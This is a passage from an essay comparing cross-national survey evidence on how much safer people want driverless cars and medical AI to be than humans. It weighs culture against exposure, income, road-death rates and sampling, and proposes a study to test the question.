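### How safe the cars would have to be

The study that comes closest to the trade-off is by Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and similar places in China and South Korea, and 1,048 gave usable answers. The method had three steps:

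1. Each participant was randomly assigned to consider the risks of either human-driven or driverless cars.
2. Participants saw a series of risks, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, and said how acceptable each was.
3. The researchers worked out what risk a given share of each group would accept, and compared the two groups.

If $f$ is the risk that the same share of people would accept, then:

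$$\text{required safety} = \frac{f_{\text{human}}}{f_{\text{driverless}}}$$

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death that half would accept from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Yearly risk of death that half would accept from driverless cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual yearly risk of death on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Average required safety of driverless cars | 5.5 times human | 4.7 times human |

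Participants in the two countries gave similar answers about how much safer driverless cars should be than human drivers, but the Chinese participants were between four and five times as strict about the risk from either type of car. A researcher who asked only about driverless cars might have concluded that Chinese people were especially hostile to them. The absolute figures are hard to take literally, since people in both countries already lived with risks far above those they called acceptable.

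Much of this demand seems to come from doubt, as in the American polls. In two further experiments, university students imagined riding in a taxi and were told that its driver, either a person or software, had the average safety record of human drivers. They were less willing to accept the risk from the software, mainly because they trusted it less. Another group of South Korean students, told that the software was five times as safe, accepted its risk as readily as a human driver's.

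Such a demand could lead to more deaths, whatever its cause. Liu and colleagues cite the policy researchers Kalra and Groves, who estimated that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years. A country that waited for a fivefold improvement would accept worse human driving in the meantime, even if nobody there cared about autonomy.

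### Patients in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals. In one question, patients said who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were about equally accurate. In another, they chose between an accurate AI that explains its reasoning and a more accurate one that doesn't.

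| | A doctor should have the final say | Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision | Prefer the more accurate AI without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 84% | 36% | 32% |
| Asia | 73% | 55% | 37% |
| North America | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| South America | 81% | 39% | 19% |
| Africa | 76% | 42% | 28% |
| Australia | 85% | 37% | 27% |

Large majorities everywhere wanted a doctor to have the final say, though patients in Asia were somewhat less insistent on this and more willing to trust AI with a vital decision. But that question assumed doctors and AI were equally accurate, so keeping the doctor in charge sacrificed no accuracy. Only the question about explanations required a sacrifice, and about 70% of patients gave up some accuracy for an explanation. Patients in Asia and Europe were the most willing to choose accuracy instead, and patients in the Americas the least,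 so the answers don't divide neatly into East and West. The patients were choosing for themselves, so the results don't measure how much harm to others they would accept.

Patients' views of AI in medicine varied more with how much they said they knew about AI than with their continent. The share with a positive view ranged from 48% in Australia to 63% in North America, but from 38% among patients who had never heard of AI to 83% among those who called themselves experts. The hospitals surveyed whichever patients were available and willing, so the figures may not represent their countries or continents.

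*Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a study of people with life-threatening heart disease, also found more agreement than difference between countries. Few patients in Germany, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom supported delegating decisions to algorithms.

### What the Moral Machine measured

Discussions of national differences often cite the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. It collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose whom it should spare. The preference for sparing the young over the old, for example, was weaker in a group of countries that included China and Japan than in other groups.

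These answers are about whose lives a self-driving car should protect. Participants couldn't choose to have a human drive instead, so the experiment can't show whether people in Japan would accept more road deaths than people in France to keep human drivers.

### Masks and collectivism

Mask wearing during the pandemic offers some evidence of how readily people accept limits on themselves for the sake of others. Jackson Lu, Peter Jin and Alexander English found that people were more likely to wear masks in more collectivist places, where people tend to put the group's needs before an individual's concerns, according to MIT News. This held after the researchers accounted for political orientation, state policies and the severity of outbreaks. Lu said that people in these cultures see a mask as a duty and "a symbol of solidarity".

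A mask also protects its wearer, so wearing one isn't always a sacrifice for others. *Beyond the surface* notes that people who were more collectivist worried more about COVID-19, and some may have worn masks out of fear for themselves. Card (2022), in *Collectivism, individualism and COVID-19 prevention*, points out that individualism can also encourage people to take precautions to protect themselves, and that earlier studies often failed to account for personality. An agreeable person might both score high on collectivism and wear a mask when asked.

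*Mask Wearing as Cultural Behavior*, which covered 45 American states, also found that political orientation was the most pervasive predictor of mask wearing, and that conservatives tended to see masks as a limit on their freedom. Two neighbours with different politics could therefore differ more in their attitudes than two countries do. Wearing a mask is also a minor inconvenience for most people, and it doesn't hand a decision to a machine. At most, the research gives a weak reason to expect collectivist societies to restrict human driving sooner.

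### Rival explanations

**Exposure to the technology** could explain some of China's greater acceptance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which people who had experience of autonomous vehicles were more likely to accept them. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found that respondents in China, Europe and the United States had similar views of conventional traffic surveillance and differed only when it used AI. Greater familiarity with AI fits this pattern better than a tendency to put the group first, which should have made Chinese respondents more favourable to conventional surveillance too. However, the researchers didn't test whether familiarity explained the difference.

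Exposure to AI can't explain all the differences. In the hospital survey, 20% of patients in Asia had never heard of AI, compared with 11% in Europe, yet patients in Asia were more willing to trust it with a vital decision. Exposure may also make people more demanding. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Americans supported moderating AI for accuracy, safety and bias more strongly than Germans did, and attributed this to AI's larger role in American society.

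Trust in governments and companies may matter more than national culture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which institutional safeguards explained trust in AI better than age, gender or education did. It also cites other research in which national culture played only a secondary role. Someone who expects regulators to keep unsafe cars off the road can welcome driverless cars and still value her own control just as much as others do.

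**Income** affects what people can use instead of a machine. Half of the hospital patients in the Global South would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 39% in the Global North. Where doctors are scarce, refusing the AI may mean a long wait or no diagnosis. But income doesn't always make a difference, since participants in middle-income China and high-income South Korea wanted driverless cars to be safer by similar factors.

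Different rates of **road deaths** could produce a gap in attitudes between countries even if everyone had the same values. Suppose everyone in China and South Korea would give up driving if this saved at least five lives a year per 100,000 people, and that driverless cars would halve road deaths. The table uses the death rates that Liu and colleagues quote.

| | Road deaths per 100,000 people | Lives saved per 100,000 people | Would people give up driving? |
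|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.8 | 9.4 | Yes |
| South Korea | 8.5 | 4.3 | No |

In this example, the difference in roads entirely explains why a poll would find one country in favour of a ban on human driving and the other against it, though a pollster might well attribute the result to culture. Some evidence suggests that people at greater risk from human drivers do think differently. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

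**The choice of participants** can also create a gap. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 67% of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans. If, in both countries, 60% of people under 35 and 30% of older people would accept driverless cars, samples with these ages would show 50% acceptance in China and 39% in the United States.

### A study that would test the trade-off

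The experiment with bird photographs described earlier could be repeated in several countries, with the stranger's losses set at the same share of a local day's wage. This would show whether people in some countries let a stranger lose more so that their own answers would count. Researchers would also need to ask about driving, because people may care about it much more. They could do so as follows:

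1. Recruit representative samples in two cities in each country, one with driverless taxis and one without.
2. Tell participants that driverless cars are safer, and ask whether they believe it.
3. Give each participant a randomly chosen number of extra deaths a year, per 100,000 people outside the car, that would result from letting people drive.
4. Ask the participant to choose between a law that allows human driving and one that doesn't.
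5. For each city, estimate the number of deaths at which half of the participants would choose the ban.

Giving respondents in every country the same numbers of deaths would remove the effect of local road safety, and asking them to choose between two laws would avoid most of the problems with rating scales. The researchers would analyse separately anyone who didn't believe the safety claim. They would also compare drivers with people who never drive, who would bear the risk without having control of a car.

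If Chinese and American participants gave different answers overall but similar ones in the cities with driverless taxis, exposure to the taxis would likely explain the difference. If the gap was just as large in those cities, and trust in regulators didn't explain it, there would be much better evidence that the two populations value human control differently.
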